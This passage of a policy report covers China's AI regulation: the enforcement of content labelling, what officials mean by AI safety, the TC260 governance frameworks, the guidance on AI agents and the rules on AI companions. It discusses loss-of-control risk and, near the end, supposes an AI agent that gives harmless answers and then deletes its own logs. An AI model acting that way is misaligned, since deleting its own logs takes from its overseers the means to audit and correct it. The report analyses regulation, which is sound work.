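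If the metadata is gone and the user has not declared that the content is AI-generated, the platform has to detect it by other means. In August 2026 the publication Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. Indicator was not testing Chinese platforms, but its results give little reason to trust detection in general. Detectors can also mistake human work for AI output. Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University quoted in 环球网's *内容创作者 明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份*, argued that platforms should make it easy to contest a "suspected" label and should not punish users severely on suspicion. The measures contain no appeal procedure.

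A user can ask for a copy without an explicit label, for instance to edit it further. The provider may agree if its user agreement states the user's duty to label the content and if it keeps logs, including a record of who received the copy, for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file, and the user must still declare and label the content before publishing it.

### Enforcement

The measures set no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws and rules. The CAC enforces labelling largely through campaigns. On 30 April 2025, four months before the measures took effect, it launched a three-month drive against AI misuse, as Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) reported. Missing labels were one of the targets, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

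On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced action against a batch of apps for breaking the new rules. Some had generated content without explicit labels or metadata, and others had failed to check uploads or give users a way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the companies, set deadlines for corrections and removed apps from stores, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. A larger sweep of social media followed in February 2026. In *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, Li (2026) called the sweep the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory. Li either overlooked the November action or considered it minor.

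A second campaign against AI misuse began in April 2026. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives results for both phases. A separate campaign on short videos started in May. In November the CAC again acted against accounts that use AI to impersonate public figures, as 每日经济新闻's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题 处置账号3961个* (2026) reported.

| Announced | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
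|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, first phase | 960,000 | 3,700 | CGTN |
| November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures | 8,700 | 11,000 | Bird & Bird |
| February 2026 | Missing AI labels | 543,000 | 13,000 | Li |
| By September 2026 | AI misuse, first phase of new campaign | 6 million | 26,000 | 香港中通社 |
| September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 香港中通社 |
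| November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures | 47,000 | 3,961 | 每日经济新闻 |

Only the February row is limited to missing labels. The campaigns also cover pornography, fake news and harm to children, among other things. The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a much higher number of accounts removed for missing labels in May 2026, but the period it covers is unclear.

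The short-video drive produced the figures that come closest to measuring compliance. In about two months, platforms removed 241,000 videos for breaking the labelling rules and added or corrected labels 1.275 million times, according to the CAC's announcement of July 2026. But these rules also cover staged scenes, and most of the cases the CAC publicised were invented dramas, such as a single father delivering food with his child. The CAC did not report how many videos the platforms had checked, so the share that lacked proper labels is unknown.

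The police handle some of the worst fakes. In August 2026 they publicised 14 cases, several involving AI, of online rumours about businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). One man had posted an AI-made video of a car crash on Douyin. Another had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, a kind of deception that labels on AI content cannot prevent. Most offenders received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges.

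### Objections to the system

The most obvious objection is that honest users carry the burden of labelling while deceivers remove the labels. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, defends the measures because they cover the whole chain of production, distribution and use. A deceiver who removes the metadata still has to get the content past the platform's checks. This is a fair answer for careless users and people who use ordinary Chinese apps, but a weaker one for determined deceivers, who can run an open-weight model at home. The duty to write metadata falls on companies that offer services, so a fake made at home may never have had an implicit label, and the platform then has to rely on detection.

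Labels may also help the authorities trace speakers. The CAC's announcement, carried by zgm.cn, lists "supervision and tracing" among their functions. The metadata identifies the service and the clip, not the user, but the provider keeps logs and knows its users' real identities, so it could probably work out who made a clip from the clip's number. Under the measures, providers are also to share label information to help fight crime. Platforms already know who posts what, so labels add little there. They would help more when the police want to find who made a satirical video that many people have reposted.

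Another complaint is that the CAC enforces its rules in bursts and is otherwise lax. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) calls the campaigns an annual mechanism, and a company that expects one each year may be tempted to wait for it to pass. Angela Huyue Zhang's description of filing as a light procedure for many companies also suggests lax enforcement. However, the CAC has announced action on labels or AI impersonation every few months since the measures took effect. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that large platforms have also expanded their detection systems, although it relies on the CAC's account.

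The penalties strengthen the complaint. The announcements of November 2025 and July 2026 mention closed accounts, summonses and apps removed from stores, but no fines. Impersonation of public figures was also still common in November 2026, when the CAC removed more than five times as many items as it had reported a year earlier. The increase could mean more fakes or a more thorough search. Companies that omit a label have risked little more than an order to add it, unless they run a small app that the CAC can remove from the stores.

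## What the regulator's officials mean by AI safety

In his *Qiushi* essay of December 2026, Zhuang writes that filing and other measures let AI develop while the state holds a "bottom line" of *anquan*. The word means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. Wang (2025) quoted a 2024 Party decision that uses it twice in one sentence, where the English version has "cybersecurity" and then "AI safety". TC260, the standards committee, titles its main document on AI risk "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English. But when Zhuang used the same Chinese phrase in an interview with the *People's Daily* (2025), the translator wrote "artificial intelligence security governance".

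CAC officials use "AI safety" to mean at least four things, which they seldom separate: the Party's political security, cybersecurity, harm to users and loss of human control over AI. A Chinese speech on "AI safety" may therefore have little to do with loss of control, which is what researchers often mean by the English phrase.

### Political security and cybersecurity

Wang's September 2025 article on cybersecurity soon turns to politics. He told officials to prevent security incidents from growing into systemic risks, to guard against online threats to political and ideological security, and to support "the stability of state power". He also quoted Xi Jinping's warning that a party cannot hold power for long if it fails to meet the challenge of the internet.

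Zhuang quotes the same warning twice in his 2026 essay. He argues that a foul online environment undermines mainstream values and social consensus, and so harms national development and security. On this view, hostile or false posts are a matter of *anquan* (safety or security) even if they injure no one. He writes that AI makes the problem worse because it has made content much easier to produce and spread.

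Cybersecurity in the ordinary sense concerns attacks on computers and networks. Wang called networks the nervous system of the economy and society, and warned that an attack could paralyse critical infrastructure with catastrophic results. Zhuang treated AI as part of cybersecurity in his interview of 2 December 2025, mentioning it in half a sentence on the "national cybersecurity barrier", after infrastructure protection and controls on sending data abroad. He wrote about infrastructure again in a June 2026 essay on the digital economy, according to Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026).

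### Harm to users and loss of control

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Yang Jianwen spoke mainly about harm to users. He named algorithmic bias, deepfakes and gaps in data security as new risks, China Daily reported, and asked for ethics guidelines, technical standards and stronger enforcement. Zhuang's essay adds algorithms that encourage addiction or show people only what they already like.

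Zhuang's essay also lists technology getting out of control among three risks that he says new technology has made more prominent, along with inaccurate information and breaches of ethics. But none of the examples that follow describes a system its operators cannot stop. For large models, he cites deepfakes, false information and "data poisoning" (corrupting the material a model learns from). He notes that agents are beginning to make decisions for themselves, but the danger he sees in this is that online criminals will exploit them.

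An unnamed CAC official was more specific on 8 May 2026, answering reporters' questions about new guidance on agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) attributes three risks to agents' autonomy and extensive permissions: privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". Two months later, Xi told an AI conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute. After Xi's speech, officials could use the phrase with little political risk.

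Wang did not use it in the published summary of his speech at an AI safety forum in Jinan on 15 September 2026. Sina's *2026年国家网络安全宣传周人工智能安全治理论坛在济南举办* (2026) reports that he called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". He proposed that regulators be tolerant, prudent and quick to adapt, that developers make AI systems more secure from within, and that everyone involved share the work of prevention. "Controllable" is a stock word in such speeches. It could mean that an operator can halt a system or that the state can supervise the company that runs it.

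Wu Dong, the chief engineer, attended a forum on AI security in Hong Kong on 14 April 2026. China Daily (2026) listed him among the guests but did not quote him.

Zhuang writes in his essay that the CAC's work used to centre on content and now covers content, conduct and actors together. He links this change to new kinds of service, such as AI companions and digital humans. The rules and guidance issued since 2024 partly support his claim.

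### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published three versions of its voluntary framework, each during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, dates the first version to 9 September 2024. The second followed on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped write the third version, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

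Each version classifies risks, matches them with technical countermeasures and then suggests policies. The second was much more explicit about catastrophe than the first. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) counted nearly thirty risks in it, including the risk that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. To guard against loss of control, it recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. It also proposed grading AI systems by their level of intelligence and the nature and scale of their use.

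The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. It says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn to optimise and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether it advances beyond what they can foresee and control. It also warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and easier to carry out on a large scale. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. Even so, the opening principles call innovation the "first priority".

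The committee's influence depends on what happens to the framework after publication. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the also voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed, and some of those on labelling have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates also help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

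### The Cybersecurity Law and the agent opinions

The Cybersecurity Law has contained an article on AI since January 2026. It commits the state to supporting research, data resources and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. In *AI Safety in China #23*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, treated the article as a policy signal that adds no binding duties. The CAC could still cite it later as a legal basis for stricter rules.

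The opinions on agents came out on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The CAC issued them with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. Some English accounts give the wrong month. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026), for instance, dates them to July, when the separate rules on AI companions took effect.

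The opinions are policy guidance, intended in large part to promote AI agents. The CAC official who presented them cited a State Council target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The official also said that safety and control should be part of research, deployment and marketing, and that the document sets "red lines" for agents. The document has no penalties or approval procedure of its own, so these red lines bind companies only where another law already binds them.

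### The rules on AI companions

The CAC and four other bodies issued binding rules on "human-like interaction services" on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. A CAC official explained that such services had spread quickly in childcare and in companionship for old people, and had raised concerns about minors, health, information security and ethics, according to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026).

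The rules for AI companions cover services to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuous emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and scientific research among the exclusions, provided they do not involve such interaction. The rules plainly cover a virtual girlfriend but not a spreadsheet assistant. A general chatbot that a lonely user confides in every night is harder to place, because its maker may have designed it as a question-and-answer tool while the user treats it as a companion.

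Providers must not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them into decisions that harm their interests. If a user shows signs of addiction, the provider must say that the answers come from AI and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. It must let users leave at once, without trying to keep them talking. When it detects a threat to someone's life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, unless other legislation provides otherwise.

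Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

A provider submits a safety assessment to the provincial internet office before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Unlike the test for ordinary chatbots, the assessment covers matters such as how long people use the service, their ages and how the provider handles emergencies. Fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) if someone's life or health suffers. The authorities can also stop a service, which is a greater threat to a large company.

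The CAC had published a stricter draft in December 2025. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the draft covered human-like AI more broadly, whereas the final text covers only AI that involves "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts everyday tools. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures", which a company with millions of users can more easily provide. The CAC made the rules on children stricter, adding the ban on virtual partners and requiring different modes for different age groups.

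The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules leave key concepts and the position of regulated companies unclear and identify vulnerable people too crudely. They would consider mental condition when judging who is vulnerable, and separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. Their point about vulnerability seems right, since a depressed thirty-year-old may be in more danger from an AI companion than a healthy pensioner.

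### Speech and dangerous capability

A critic could argue these texts show that the CAC prioritizes governing speech over dangerous capability, meaning a model's ability to do harm itself or help someone else do it. The CAC can keep any public AI service off the market, but its binding tests mostly measure the content of models' answers, and loss of control appears only in speeches and voluntary texts.

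The CAC has much less control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. TC260 acknowledged in 2025 that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its main answer was that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call the proposed countermeasures unsatisfying.

The regulator's tests focus on speech, and the filing standard's list of risks includes no dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI likewise found in *AI Safety in China #21* that the first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out emerging "frontier" risks, those of the most advanced models. But tests of speech could still catch some dangerous capabilities. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent does so in words, so a question bank could catch it. The same method would miss an AI agent that gives harmless answers and then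 deletes its own logs.

The critic's claim mostly holds for loss of control. The framework is voluntary, the agent opinions are guidance, and the article in the Cybersecurity Law imposes no duties on companies. The companion rules come closest to an exception. They require a provider that discovers a major safety risk to act, for instance by restricting functions or suspending the service. This requirement could apply to a system that had escaped its operator's control, but the CAC wrote it for products that harm their users.

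"Speech" is too narrow a description because the companion rules also regulate how a service behaves, as Zhuang claims. They require a provider to interrupt a long session or call a guardian. These duties protect users from a product but do little about a model that can attack a power grid. The critic's conclusion would be more accurate if it said that the binding rules govern speech and the treatment of users much more than dangerous capability.

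Defenders of the CAC can reply that it could use the filing process to test capability whenever it chose. Without a new law, TC260 could require companies to add questions on weapons or hacking to their question banks. Timing also explains part of the gap, because the committee finished the filing standard in spring 2025, before the second framework described the risk from weapons knowledge in detail. Tests for agents would take longer to develop. They need simulated computers and tools for the agent to use, and Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI safety as immature in China and elsewhere.

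New standards may also fill part of the gap. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, who called at its first meeting in March 2026 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, as Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, and it has published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also includes limits on autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, which would help against loss of control if they became mandatory.

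Better standards would not cover research and internal use. The filing process exempts both, and Latham & Watkins expects the companion rules to do the same. A company could train a dangerous model and use it to build a better one without having to file either model. TC260's warning about self-improving AI concerns this kind of work, much of which would happen inside laboratories before any product existed.

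In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued separate measures that do cover research. They require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. But each committee belongs to the institution whose projects it reviews, and an institution may hire an outside centre to do the review instead. How much these reviews will restrain a leading laboratory depends on supporting standards that two state-linked institutes were still planning that spring.

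### How outside analysts read the policy

Sheehan and Singer conclude that concern about political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules and probably will remain so, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They also think that the government gives more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice. But they take the framework seriously as a plan for Chinese regulators and companies, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic event rather than at the United Nations a week later. They think its technical detail may mean that Beijing is starting to act on what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety.

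Concordia AI reports a similar shift. It belongs to TC260's working group, so it has good access but also a reason to describe the group's progress kindly. Its reports are not always favourable. Around the end of 2025, *AI Safety in China #24* noted that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, judging by the headlines in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI was reporting that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. Official concern seems to have grown considerably in less than a year.

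CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers still largely regard AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate centres on whether it could threaten humanity. The Chinese view helps explain why the CAC relies on standards and has not restricted AI development itself.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risk but argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, because the Party's political goals remain central to that idea. Adding capability tests to the filing process would not answer this more basic objection, since a company would still have to pass the political questions to get its filing number.
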